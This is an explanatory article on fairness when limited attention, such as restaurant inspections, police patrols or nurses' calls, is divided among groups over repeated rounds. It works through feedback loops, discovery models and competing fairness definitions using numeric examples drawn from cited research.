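# Fairness when scarce attention is divided among groups over time

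## The problem of dividing attention again and again

Many organizations cannot check everything they oversee. Health inspectors visit some restaurants, auditors open some tax returns, moderators read some posts, nurses telephone some patients, and police patrol some streets. Somebody has to decide how much of this attention each group gets, and then decide again the next day or month, usually knowing the results of earlier decisions. Research on fairness in repeated allocation studies how these decisions affect differences between groups over time. A district that starts with fewer inspections may fall further behind or catch up, and a single day's figures are rarely enough to tell which.

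Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and ten restaurant inspectors who can each make one visit a day. Every evening, a manager decides how many of the next day's ten visits go to each district. Real workloads are much heavier. In Xiaoshan, a district of the Chinese city of Hangzhou, 58 officials oversee more than 7,300 restaurants that sell online (张, 2026, *“互联网+AI监管”24小时全自动巡检 餐饮后厨有了智慧眼*). Chicago's health department must inspect more than 16,000 food establishments with a limited number of inspectors (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021, *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*).

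### Allocators, units and incidents

The manager in this example is the *allocator*, meaning the person, agency or program that divides the attention. The allocator is often a combination of these. In June 2025 the FDA, the US food and drug regulator, announced that it was using Elsa, a tool built on a language model, to identify high-priority inspection targets, so its allocator included both an agency and a program.

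A *unit of attention* is the smallest amount the allocator can assign. Here it is one visit, and in other settings it is one phone call or one officer's shift. The allocator divides these units among *groups* of people. An *incident* is an event or need that attention could find or serve, such as a serious food-safety violation. A group's *incident rate* is the average number of incidents it has per round.

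A group's *discovery rate* is the share of its incidents that the allocator finds or serves. If South has six violations on Tuesday and inspectors find three, its discovery rate that day is 50%. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) measures the rate over a longer period by dividing all the incidents found by all the incidents that occurred. Averaging the daily rates can give a different answer, because a quiet day then counts as much as a busy one.

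In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) combine these pieces in a general model. The allocator has $V$ units and gives $v_i$ of them to group $i$, where the $v_i$ sum to at most $V$. The number of incidents in group $i$, $c_i$, varies randomly from round to round, and the allocator does not know its distribution.

### One round, step by step

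On Monday evening the manager assigns seven visits to North and three to South, perhaps because North has always had more staff. Suppose that six violations occur in each district on Tuesday, and that an inspector always finds a violation if one is left. The seven inspectors in North find all six, and one of them finds nothing. The three in South find three.

| Tuesday | North | South |
|---|---|---|
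| Visits assigned | 7 | 3 |
| Violations that occurred | 6 | 6 |
| Violations found | 6 | 3 |
| What the manager learns | exactly 6 | at least 3 |
| Discovery rate | 100% | 50% |

The manager records both results, but North's is more informative. Because one inspector in North found nothing, the manager can be sure that North had exactly six violations. In South every visit found a violation, so the manager learns only that there were at least three. South's figure is a *censored count*, a count limited by the attention assigned. If no inspector had gone to South, the manager would have learned nothing new about it. Elzayn and colleagues point out that an allocator that keeps sending no units to a group stops updating its estimate for that group, even if the estimate is wrong.

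A natural rule for the next assignment is to divide the visits in proportion to the violations found. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, set a similar goal for police patrols, that an area with a given percentage of the crime should get the same percentage of the police. But the manager doesn't know the true number of violations in each district, only that six were found in one and three in the other. Splitting ten visits two to one gives 6.7 and 3.3, which round to seven and three. So the assignments for Wednesday and Thursday are the same as Tuesday's. As long as the restaurants stay as they are, the manager can follow this rule for a year without finding out that the two districts are alike.

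Complaints from diners would help, because a complaint from South reaches the manager however few inspectors went there. Ensign and colleagues similarly separate *discovered incidents*, which are recorded because an officer was there, from *reported incidents*, which residents phone in themselves. How much complaints help depends on how readily people complain, which may also differ between districts.

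### Feedback through the records and through the groups

A *feedback loop* is a process in which past allocations affect the data or the conditions that determine later ones. In the example so far, the restaurants never changed, and past allocations affected later ones only through the manager's records.

The rules of some inspection systems create this kind of loop. In New York, as Healy (2026) explains in *Threshold Effects in Restaurant Inspections*, a restaurant that collects 14 or more violation points on an initial inspection gets a second, unannounced one within a few weeks, so the findings of one visit help determine where inspectors go next. Insurers face the same problem with suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a "most-likely" strategy, under which the insurer investigates the claims with the highest predicted probability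 of fraud, and a randomized variant that still favors those claims but leaves room for others. The randomization helps the insurer learn about types of fraud that its model rates as unlikely, which it might otherwise never discover.

Attention can also change the groups. A restaurant owner who is fined may buy a new refrigerator, and one who hasn't seen an inspector for two years may stop bothering to follow the rules. Suppose that after some weeks of seven visits to North and three to South, North is down to five violations a day and South is up to seven. Inspectors now find all five in North but only three of the seven in South, so South's discovery rate has dropped to 43%. The proportional rule, applied to the five and three violations found, now gives North six visits and South four. The change in the restaurants has made South's food more dangerous, but it has also moved one visit back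 to South.

The push can go the other way. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from lending in which a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A fine that leaves an owner unable to afford the refrigerator would work the same way.

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by what a decision changes: who turns up, what people are actually like, what is recorded about them, how things turn out for them, or the data a program learns from. Several of these loops can run at once. The reviewers conclude that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias, so knowing that a loop exists is not enough to tell whether a gap between groups will grow.

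The route the feedback takes matters because the remedies differ. A few randomly chosen visits to South each week would improve the manager's records but would not undo two years of neglect. The routes are also hard to tell apart from the records alone. If visits to South fall from five to three and violations found there fall from five to three, the manager cannot tell whether the kitchens got any cleaner. Researchers often simplify by excluding one route. Elzayn and colleagues hold the incident distributions fixed, which leaves only the feedback through the records. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, instead simulate sites whose incident rates respond to attention.

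### Wanted and unwanted attention

A larger share of attention can help or harm a group, depending on the intervention. If the ten units were calls from nurses offering help, people in South could reasonably object to getting three of them, but if they were police stops or tax audits, people in North might be the ones to object. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a toolkit for checking prediction systems for bias, separates assistive interventions, such as housing help for people at risk of homelessness, from punitive ones, such as housing inspections that end in fines and repair bills. It recommends looking mainly at the people wrongly left out when the intervention is assistive, and at those wrongly selected when it could hurt people.

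A restaurant inspection protects the people who eat there but may cost the owner money. Singh and colleagues count early detection of a critical violation as an advantage for the neighborhood, and they note that an earlier analysis criticized the same Chicago scheduling model as unfair to restaurants. Both views are reasonable, but they can support opposite decisions, since moving visits from North to South helps diners in South and burdens owners there.

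The discovery rate covers only part of this, because it measures how many incidents are found and leaves out restaurants with nothing wrong. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that their fairness condition, which compares discovery rates, does not restrict how everyone else is treated. The number of blameless people who receive attention depends on how accurately each unit of attention is targeted.

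### Precise and random discovery

The inspectors in the example went straight to the violations. This is *precise discovery*, in which every unit finds an incident while any remain, so $v$ units in a group with $c$ incidents find $\min(v, c)$ of them. Elzayn and colleagues contrast this with the opposite extreme, *random discovery*, in which every unit checks a person (or restaurant) picked at random. In a district with $m$ restaurants and $c$ violations, $v$ random visits find $vc/m$ violations on average, so the expected discovery rate is $v/m$ regardless of the number of violations.

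The two assumptions give very different discovery rates for the same day. If each district has 100 restaurants, then with random discovery Tuesday's seven visits to North find 0.42 violations on average and the three to South find 0.18. The discovery rates are 7% and 3%, compared with 100% and 50% under precise discovery. With random discovery, an average of more than nine of the ten visits go to restaurants with nothing wrong, which matters a good deal if the attention is unwanted.

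Whether a division counts as equal can also depend on the assumption about how inspectors discover violations. Suppose North has eight violations and South has four, and the manager sends five inspectors to each district. With precise discovery, they find five of the eight violations in North, or 63%, and all four in South. With random discovery, the discovery rate is 5% in both districts.

The way to repair the records also depends on whether discovery is random or precise. If discovery is random, the manager can divide violations found by visits made and, after enough visits, get a sound estimate of how common violations are in each district. With precise discovery, the same calculation for the original Tuesday gives six-sevenths for North and one for South, so South looks worse than North although the two are identical.

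Real inspectors fall in between, and not all at the same point. In the Chicago data, inspectors are grouped into six clusters by how often they cite critical violations, and Singh and colleagues report a rate of 2.5% for the lowest cluster and 41% for the highest. They looked at restaurants visited by inspectors from more than one cluster and confirmed that the inspectors, not the restaurants, caused the difference. Each inspector works in a limited part of the city, so two neighborhoods with equally dirty kitchens can have very different records. Elzayn and colleagues assume that discovery works the same way in every group. They leave cases where it differs to future work, and Chicago looks like one of them.

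### Finding a rule by trial and error

A person can write the manager's rule, as with the proportional rule above, or a program can search for one by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error in a simulation. Srinivasan (2020) describes the basic loop in *ML-fairness-gym*, an introduction to Google's software for such simulations. The program chooses an action, the simulated world changes in response, and the program receives an observation that informs its next action. For the ten inspectors, the action is a split such as seven and three, and the observation is the day's finds.

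After each round the program also receives a reward, a number that the researchers define. One version of the attention problem in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* uses the incidents found minus a quarter of the incidents missed. A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each situation, and the program adjusts its policy over many simulated rounds to raise the expected total

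$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, call this a prevalent strategy for studying fairness over time. Its attraction is that later consequences count. An extra visit to South may find nothing today and still be worth making for what it prevents next month.

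The resulting *learned policy* depends heavily on the reward. Yu and colleagues observe that if researchers add a penalty for unfairness, they have to choose how much it weighs against incidents found, and the program may exploit a bad choice. A reward that subtracts missed incidents can be computed only in a simulation, because a real manager never learns how many incidents the inspectors missed.

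### What each kind of evidence can establish

Ensign and colleagues prove their results for a model with explicit assumptions: a single officer, two areas, records that contain only counts, and officers who discover crime at its true rate. The results are certain wherever those assumptions hold, but real police departments won't meet all of them. Some of the assumptions are deliberately generous, which makes the results more useful. If a feedback loop runs away even when officers record crime accurately, biased officers are not needed to explain it.

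Simulations with artificial groups can handle cases too complicated for a proof, with both kinds of feedback operating at once. *FairSense* (2025) presents one such simulation tool and describes the method as "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on how accurately the model represents the environment. If a programmer builds in the assumption that neglected districts get worse, the simulation will reproduce that decline, but it can also show how fast it happens and under which rules.

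Simulations on recorded data start from realistic numbers, but the records depend on where attention went in the past. Elzayn and colleagues treat the number of crimes reported to the Philadelphia police as the true number, but caution that some crimes may not have been reported. Singh and colleagues rearrange the dates of real inspections, keeping the number per day and the inspector for each. This shows how much sooner inspectors could have reached the violations they eventually cited. It cannot reveal violations that a lenient inspector did not cite, and it assumes that a kitchen that was dirty in late October would also have been dirty in early September.

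In a randomized field trial, researchers choose by lottery who gets attention and then compare outcomes. This random assignment makes trials the best evidence on whether attention changes the groups. However, trials tend to be short and local, and if they measure incidents found, more visits can raise the count even when no more incidents occur.

Records of systems in use cover real consequences, often at a scale no trial could match, but usually without random assignment. In Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, software scores camera images of restaurant kitchens. Owners who score below 60 get text messages and automated calls, and officials visit those who twice fail to make corrections. 张 reports that, according to regulators, the share of restaurants scoring below 60 fell from nearly 29% to under 4% in the system's first year. Owners may have cleaned their kitchens, learned to avoid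 what the software penalizes, or both. Because the system covers every delivery restaurant in the province, there is no comparison group to help separate these explanations.

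## Definitions of fairness for repeated allocation

To show that a gap between groups has widened, researchers first have to decide which gap to measure. They have proposed many definitions of fairness, and a division of attention that satisfies one often violates another. The definitions differ in what must be equal between groups and over what period.

### What should be equal

Suppose an allocator has 10 units to divide between two groups of 1,000 people each. Group A has 20 incidents and group B has 5. As before, $v_i$ is the number of units that group $i$ gets and $c_i$ is its number of incidents. To keep the comparison simple, assume the allocator knows both incident counts, although a real one usually wouldn't.

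The simplest rule is equal units, $v_A = v_B$, which gives each group five. Anyone can check it without counting incidents. Under precise discovery, however, five units find 25% of the incidents in A and 100% of those in B.

Another rule assigns units in proportion to incidents, so that $v_A/c_A = v_B/c_B$. Group A then gets eight units and B gets two. Ensign and colleagues set this standard for police patrols.

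Elzayn and colleagues prefer equal discovery rates. They adapt the idea of *equality of opportunity* from research on prediction systems. In policing, it means that two people who commit the same crime in different districts should be about equally likely to face arrest. Because the number of incidents varies from round to round, they define a group's rate as an average,

$$f_i(v_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{incidents found in group } i}{c_i}\right],$$

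and call a division fair if $|f_A(v_A) - f_B(v_B)| \le \alpha$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the gap that the allocator tolerates. At 0 the rates must match exactly, and at 1 the rule has no force.

In the example, equal discovery rates under precise discovery require eight units for A and two for B, the same division as under the proportional rule. This division finds 40% of the incidents in each group. Under random discovery, a group's expected rate depends only on its units and its population. Equal rates here require five units each, and each group's rate is 0.5%. If A had 4,000 people, it would get eight of the ten units however few incidents it had.

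Under precise discovery, the proportional rule can also produce unequal discovery rates when the counts vary. Suppose B has one incident on half of the days and nine on the others, which still averages five. Two units find the only incident on a quiet day and two of the nine on a busy day, so B's average daily rate is 61%, compared with 40% in A. But over one quiet and one busy day, the two units find three of B's ten incidents, or 30%. The same division therefore favors B if the allocator averages daily rates, and A if it divides total discoveries by total incidents. With whole units, the average daily rates are closest when A gets nine units and B gets one, at 45% and 56%. So the allocator would have to accept an $\alpha$ of at least 0.11.

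Economists often define fairness in terms of each group's *utility*, $u_i$, which is how well off the group is. One approach is to maximize the utility of the worst-off group, $\min(u_A, u_B)$. Another is to maximize the product $u_A \times u_B$, known as *Nash welfare*. The product is zero if either group gets nothing, and for a given total it is largest when the two utilities are equal. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, apply both ideas to groups. They define a group's utility as the number of its members whom the allocator correctly serves, relative to the group's size. Since A and B are the same size, we can count the incidents found in each.

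Under precise discovery, both approaches give each group five units, because finding five incidents in each group maximizes both the minimum and the product. Under random discovery, a unit in B finds only a quarter as many incidents as a unit in A, so B needs four times as many units to find the same number. The worst-off rule therefore gives two units to A and eight to B, while giving each group five units still maximizes the product.

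Nash welfare has an unusual advantage, called scale invariance by Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer in *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*. Doubling all of one group's utilities doubles every product, so the order of the products doesn't change. The worst-off rule isn't scale invariant. If the allocator measures utility by discovery rates instead of incidents found, the worst-off rule's allocation under precise discovery changes from five and five to eight and two, while the product rule's stays at five and five. Scale invariance helps when nobody can say how a violation in one district compares with one in another, but it won't satisfy someone who objects that only 25% of A's incidents are found.

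A fairness rule may also reduce the total number of incidents found. The *price of fairness* is the best total without the rule divided by the best total with it. Under precise discovery, the allocator finds ten incidents with any of these divisions, so the price is 1. Under random discovery, the allocator would find the most incidents, 0.2 on average, by sending all ten units to A, and each rule has a price above 1.

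| Definition | Units to A and B, precise discovery | Share of incidents found | Units to A and B, random discovery | Price of fairness, random discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal units | 5 and 5 | 25% and 100% | 5 and 5 | 1.6 |
| Units in proportion to incidents | 8 and 2 | 40% and 40% | 8 and 2 | 1.2 |
| Equal discovery rates | 8 and 2 | 40% and 40% | 5 and 5 | 1.6 |
| Best result for the worst-off group (incidents found) | 5 and 5 | 25% and 100% | 2 and 8 | 2.5 |
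| Largest product (Nash welfare) | 5 and 5 | 25% and 100% | 5 and 5 | 1.6 |

The price of fairness can be far higher when the allocator can predict needs well in one group and badly in another. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this price has no upper limit under equality of opportunity or the worst-off rule. If predictions for the second group are almost useless, the allocator has to give that group nearly everything to equalize results. The price is bounded under their version of Nash welfare because the product also rewards a higher total.

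Bachmat and Livni Navon also suggest a milder form of equal opportunity that counts only the incidents the allocator could have found by sending every unit to that group. In the example, under precise discovery, the rule counts ten of A's incidents and all five of B's. Dividing the units 6.7 to 3.3 finds two-thirds of each group's count. The milder rule limits the share of discoveries lost to fairness, but it gives less help to a group whose needs are hard to detect.

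These utilities count being found as a benefit, so they suit nurses' calls better than tax audits. Equal discovery rates don't depend on that assumption, and Elzayn and colleagues use the same formula for arrests and job advertisements.

### Equal conditions in the groups

All the definitions so far compare what the allocator does for each group. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, separate this from the state of the groups themselves. They call equal treatment or performance in a given period *short-term fairness*. *Long-term fairness*, in their sense, means that the groups end up alike in the characteristics that matter. For the attention problem, short-term fairness concerns the units each site receives, and long-term fairness concerns how incidents are distributed across the sites. A simple version of the long-term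 condition is

$$|r_{A,T} - r_{B,T}| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $r_{i,T}$ is the incident rate of group $i$ in some late round $T$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerated gap. Hu and colleagues compare whole distributions, using the average distance one would have to move the values in one group to reproduce the other.

Whether a division of the ten units satisfies this condition depends on how the groups respond to attention. Giving each group five units might leave A at 20 incidents and B at 5 forever. Hu and colleagues give a similar example from lending, in which a bank sets different approval thresholds to equalize outcomes, but the gap in credit scores remains. They still want short-term fairness in every round, partly because the law requires it in areas such as employment.

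A weakness of comparing the groups only at the end is that the gap closes whether A falls from 20 incidents to 5 or B rises from 5 to 20. An older measure that Hu and colleagues describe addresses this by comparing the disadvantaged group with its own starting point and classifying the change as improvement, stagnation or active harm. An allocator could use both measures, and also compare the better-off group with its own starting point.

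### Equality in each round and in total

Most fairness definitions in machine learning assume a static system, as Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, observe. In repeated allocation, an obvious way to extend such a definition is to apply it in every round. This is *per-round fairness*. *Cumulative fairness* requires equality of the totals over many rounds, and the first doesn't guarantee the second:

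| | Group A: incidents found | Group B: incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | 50 of 100 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Day two | 9 of 10 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both days | 59 of 110 (54%) | 95 of 110 (86%) |

The discovery rates are equal on both days, and both groups have 110 incidents in all, yet the allocator finds far more of B's. Srinivasan reports this effect in a lending simulation. At every step, the simulated bank gave loans to the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, but the shares over the whole simulation still differed. She describes this as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

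The two groups' cumulative rates differ because each is an average of the group's daily rates, weighted by the share of the group's incidents that fell on each day. Most of A's incidents came on the day the allocator could find only half, and most of B's came on the day it could find 90%. If the two groups' incidents had risen and fallen in proportion, the weights would have matched and the cumulative rates would have been equal.

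Equalizing the totals is also hard. Under precise discovery, the allocator in the table used 55 units on day one and 99 on day two. Even if it had sent all 55 to A on day one and covered all ten of A's incidents on day two, it would have found only 65 of A's 110 incidents. The other 89 units on day two would have found 89 incidents in B. To equalize the totals, it would have had to leave 24 of those units idle or move some to day one. A cumulative rule therefore works much better for an allocator that can save units for busy days.

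The period over which fairness is measured matters for Nash welfare too. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which an allocator chooses among three options every round: give the first of two people three points of reward and the second none, give the second three and the first none, or give each person one. The third option has the largest product of rewards within a round, since $1 \times 1$ is more than $3 \times 0$. But alternating between the first two gives each person an average of 1.5 points a round, which is better for both. Freeman and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing the product of long-run totals. An allocator can approximate this by choosing, in each round, the option that gives the largest product of the totals so far.

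### When there is only one unit to give

Per-round equality fails when the allocator has one indivisible unit. If groups A and B each have one incident and there is only one inspector, the group that gets the inspector has a discovery rate of 100% and the other has a rate of zero. The only way to equalize the rates is to send the inspector to neither group.

The allocator can hold a lottery, which equalizes the groups' chances, or let them take turns, which equalizes their totals. If a fair coin flip decides which of two groups gets a visit each day, each group gets 50 visits on average over 100 days, but a final gap of ten visits would not be unusual. If the groups take strict turns, the gap never exceeds one visit.

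En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, use lotteries. Their main example is the resettlement of refugees, who arrive in batches and need places in towns with limited capacity. A program that maximizes total employment might send one refugee to a city with many jobs and a nearly identical one to a remote area, to save the city's last place for someone who may arrive later. To prevent this, the rule limits the difference between the expected outcomes of two people in the same batch:

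$$\gamma \,(\text{expected outcome of person 1} - \text{expected outcome of person 2}) \le \text{distance between them}.$$

The distance measures how different the two people are, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the rule stricter. Two identical people must have equal expected outcomes, though one may win the lottery and the other lose. En and colleagues prove that the price of fairness grows at most in proportion to $\gamma$. They acknowledge that guaranteeing equal actual outcomes would drastically reduce the total benefit when goods are indivisible. Their rule compares people only within a batch, so two identical families who arrive a week apart can have very different chances.

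Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units*, look at the long run instead. They measure a *filling ratio*, the share of a group's requested units that the allocator supplies. A policy is fair at level $\alpha$ if, for every group $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{units supplied to } i] \;\ge\; \alpha\,\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[\text{units requested by } i].$$

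Here $\alpha$ is a guaranteed level of service, whereas in Elzayn and colleagues' rule it is the tolerated gap. The weight $\beta_i$ is 1 for the groups with the highest priority and lower for the others. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a group with weight 1 can expect at least 60% of what it requests, and a group with weight 0.5 can expect at least 30%.

The formula divides one average by another, and Averbakh and colleagues show why averaging the daily ratios would be worse. Suppose one group requests one unit every day and another requests 100 units on only one day in every 100, so both request one unit a day on average. If days without requests count as fully served, the second group's average daily ratio is 99% even if it never receives a unit, whereas its ratio of averages is zero.

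Over many independent days, the ratio of the actual totals converges to the ratio of the averages, so a food bank that treats a group unfairly on one day can still meet the standard over a year. The highest achievable $\alpha$ depends on the load $R$, which is the expected demand, weighted by priority, divided by the number of units available. If the pattern of requests can change during the day, the best guarantee any policy can give is $1/(1+R)$. If the pattern is constant, the guarantee rises to at least $(1-e^{-R})/R$. When demand equals supply ($R = 1$), these guarantees are 50% and 63%. Averbakh and colleagues also prove that an allocator that must either fill a request completely or reject it can't match either guarantee.

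Filling ratios have two limitations when applied to inspections. The allocator sees every request, so the ratio covers reported needs but not undiscovered violations. The convergence also requires days to be independent, but a neglected district may need more attention the next day because of the neglect.

### Judging a whole history

Cumulative fairness ignores the order of events, which can matter a great deal. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of distributing 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In the first, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B gets the same in each of the last two. In the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, but people in country B might reasonably prefer the second.

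Alamdari and colleagues split a fairness measure into parts. A status function $U$ gives each party a number based on the history so far, such as the total doses it has received. Another function, $W$, combines these numbers into a score, such as their minimum or product. *Long-term fairness* is the score at the end only. *Periodic fairness* combines the statuses at regular checkpoints, such as the end of each month, and *anytime fairness* combines them after every step. *Bounded fairness* sets the checkpoints by events, such as the delivery of every millionth dose.

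Under the first vaccine plan, the gap between the countries' running totals is 20,000 doses after one month, then 40,000, 20,000 and zero in the following months. Under the second, it is always zero. A long-term measure therefore rates the plans equally, while a monthly measure rates the second higher. Anytime fairness differs from per-round equality because the status is a running total. When groups take turns with a single inspector, every round is unequal, but their running totals never differ by more than one visit.

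The order in which the measure combines countries and months also matters. Suppose the 20,000-dose shipments go to A, B, B and A. A is ahead by 20,000 doses after the first month, B is ahead by 20,000 after the third, and they are even after the second and fourth. A measure that scores each month separately and then adds the scores counts two unfair months. If the measure instead adds up each country's leads and deficits first, they cancel and it shows no unfairness. Alamdari and colleagues allow both orders and leave the choice to whoever designs the measure.

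Some real programs already take past allocations into account. Alamdari and colleagues cite COVAX, the international program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used each country's past deliveries as an input.

### How much of the past to remember

A policy that has to keep running totals fair needs information about the past, since two districts with identical kitchens today may have had very different numbers of visits last year. Alamdari and colleagues provide this by adding a memory, such as each group's total so far, to the policy's input.

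Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that this memory becomes a burden when a program has to learn the policy by trial and error. They compare three kinds of memory. If $u_i^t$ is what group $i$ receives in round $t$, the memory $Z_i^t$ can be

$$Z_i^t = u_i^t, \qquad Z_i^t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} u_i^k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Z_i^t = \gamma Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t.$$

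The first keeps only the current round, the second keeps everything, and the third multiplies the past by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 in every round, so that old allocations gradually fade. (This $\gamma$ discounts the past, unlike the one in the reward formula for reinforcement learning, which discounts the future.)

If a group can receive at most one unit per round, its full total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the program has to learn what to do at every level up to that. With several groups, the number of possible combinations multiplies. The discounted memory, by contrast, can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Kumar and Yeoh describe the speed of forgetting by a half-life, the number of rounds after which an allocation counts half as much. The half-life is about 7 rounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

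They tested this with ten simulated recipients and two indivisible resources per round. Two recipients consistently valued the resources more than the others did, so a program that pursued only total value would have kept favoring them. A program with full memory learned to share fairly when each run lasted up to 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it did no better than a program with no memory. Programs with discounted memory continued to learn. A short half-life was enough for Nash welfare, but improving the position of the worst-off recipient took a longer one.

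The experiment shows only that one common learning method fails when its inputs keep growing, not that full memory is unworkable. An allocator can often store less without losing relevant information. Alamdari and colleagues tried a memory that records only how much more each recipient has than the one with the least. These differences stay small as long as the policy keeps the recipients' totals close.

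Kumar and Yeoh also argue that discounting is fairer in some cases. Suppose Alice is alone for ten rounds and receives one unit in each, and then Bob arrives. With full memory, a rule that favors whoever has less gives Bob the next ten units, although Alice took nothing from him. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Bob gets five in a row before the two begin to take turns.

The case for forgetting is weaker when the past imbalance was itself an injustice. With one round a day and $\gamma = 0.99$, a visit that a district missed a year ago has less than 3% of its original weight. An allocator could neglect a district for years and soon afterwards have almost no obligation to make up for it. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological evidence that people judge distant events less severely, but such judgments don't show that old neglect matters less. They also mention long-term health care and education funding as areas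 where full memory is especially relevant.

### Credits and karma

In the Alice and Bob example, a running total doesn't record why one of them has less. Credit schemes are meant to record this by counting only what one party gave up for another. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, study organizations that pool resources such as computers. Each organization contributes a fixed number of units per round, called its *endowment*, and its needs vary over time.

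In their example, three members contribute one unit each for three rounds. The first two need two units in every round. The third needs nothing in the first two rounds and six units in the last. A rule that maximizes the worst-off member's result in each round, ignoring earlier rounds, gives the first two members 1.5 units each in rounds one and two. In round three, all three members need more than one unit, so each gets one. The totals are 4, 4 and 1, although each member needed six units overall and the third lent out two of its own.

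Under *credit fairness*, the third member would start round three with two credits, and the others would owe one each. It could then claim all three units, which would make every total equal to 3. Zahedi and Freeman set five conditions for such a system:

- Members who use less than their endowment can't lose credits, and members who use more can't gain any. The change in credits can't be larger than the difference in units.
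- A member whose units others needed gains at least one credit for each unit lent.
- The total number of credits never grows.
- Members who need it always get at least their endowment, minus whatever they owe.
- Nobody gets more than their endowment adjusted for credits while someone who still needs units gets less than theirs.

Giving priority to whoever has the lowest running total fails these conditions. Under this rule, a member can even end up with less than if it had kept its own units, which gives it a reason to quit the pool.

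A similar scheme could work for inspections or health calls. Two districts might each be entitled to five nurses' calls a day, and a district that needs none on Monday could lend its five and reclaim them in a bad week. The districts would have to want the calls and report their needs honestly, and credits don't ensure honest reporting. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no scheme that ignores the members' identities can combine credit fairness, full use of the resources and protection against false reports. Their mechanism achieves the first two, but deters lying only by members who don't think about future rounds.

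*Karma* schemes address the honesty problem by making people spend tokens for priority. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with fast lanes on a highway. Every driver has tokens and can bid some of them each day to use the fast lane. The highest bidders get in, and the system shares the tokens they spend among all the drivers. Nobody can buy or sell tokens, so being rich doesn't help, and a driver who exaggerates today's urgency has fewer tokens for tomorrow. Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, drivers who bid in their own interest produce the outcome with the largest long-run Nash welfare. The scheme depends on people knowing how urgent their needs are, so a diner who doesn't know that a kitchen is dirty can't bid for an inspection.

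### Attention in search rankings

A platform that ranks search results influences how much attention viewers give each one. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) argue that drivers, hosts and job seekers who depend on such platforms should receive attention in proportion to their relevance to the search.

A single ranking can rarely divide attention in proportion to relevance, because viewers concentrate on the top few positions even when the results are almost equally good. Suppose three equally relevant hosts appear in a fixed order, and the positions attract 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. The first host gets six times as much attention as the third. If the platform rotates the order over three searches, each host gets the same total.

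Biega and colleagues therefore require equality over a series of rankings. If $a_i^j$ is the attention that person $i$ receives in ranking $j$, and $r_i^j$ is that person's relevance, then the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_j a_i^j}{\sum_j r_i^j}$$

should be the same for everyone. They call this *amortized* fairness, since a later ranking can make up for an earlier one. To measure departures from it, they scale attention and relevance to be comparable and add up the differences between each person's two totals. In the example, the fixed order has an unfairness of 1.6 after three searches and the rotation has an unfairness of zero.

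When some results really are better than others, rotation means that viewers sometimes see worse ones near the top. Biega and colleagues let the platform set a minimum quality for each ranking and reduce unfairness as far as that limit allows. The definition also relies on relevance scores from the platform's own system, so if the system underrates a group, attention in proportion to relevance gives that group too little. For rankings that people suspect of bias, Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention regardless of relevance, which is similar to the equal-units rule.

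### The objection to fixed targets

Some philosophers doubt that choosing among such formulas is the right way to pursue justice. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks object to the usual method in machine learning, which is to describe an ideally fair state, express it as a statistic, and adjust the system until the statistic reaches its target.

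Their objection is partly practical. Two situations with identical statistics can develop in opposite ways, so an allocator can't decide what to do from the statistics alone. Group A might have 20 incidents to group B's 5 because inspectors have neglected A, or because heavy fines have left A's restaurants unable to afford repairs. More visits could help A in the first case but harm it in the second.

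Fazelpour and colleagues also have moral reasons for proposing to judge the whole *trajectory*, meaning the path that a society takes under a policy. Societies rarely arrive at a final state, and a good final state doesn't excuse every injustice on the way to it. The researchers would also prefer policies that work reasonably well under many conditions to ones that reach an ideal state only if every assumption holds.

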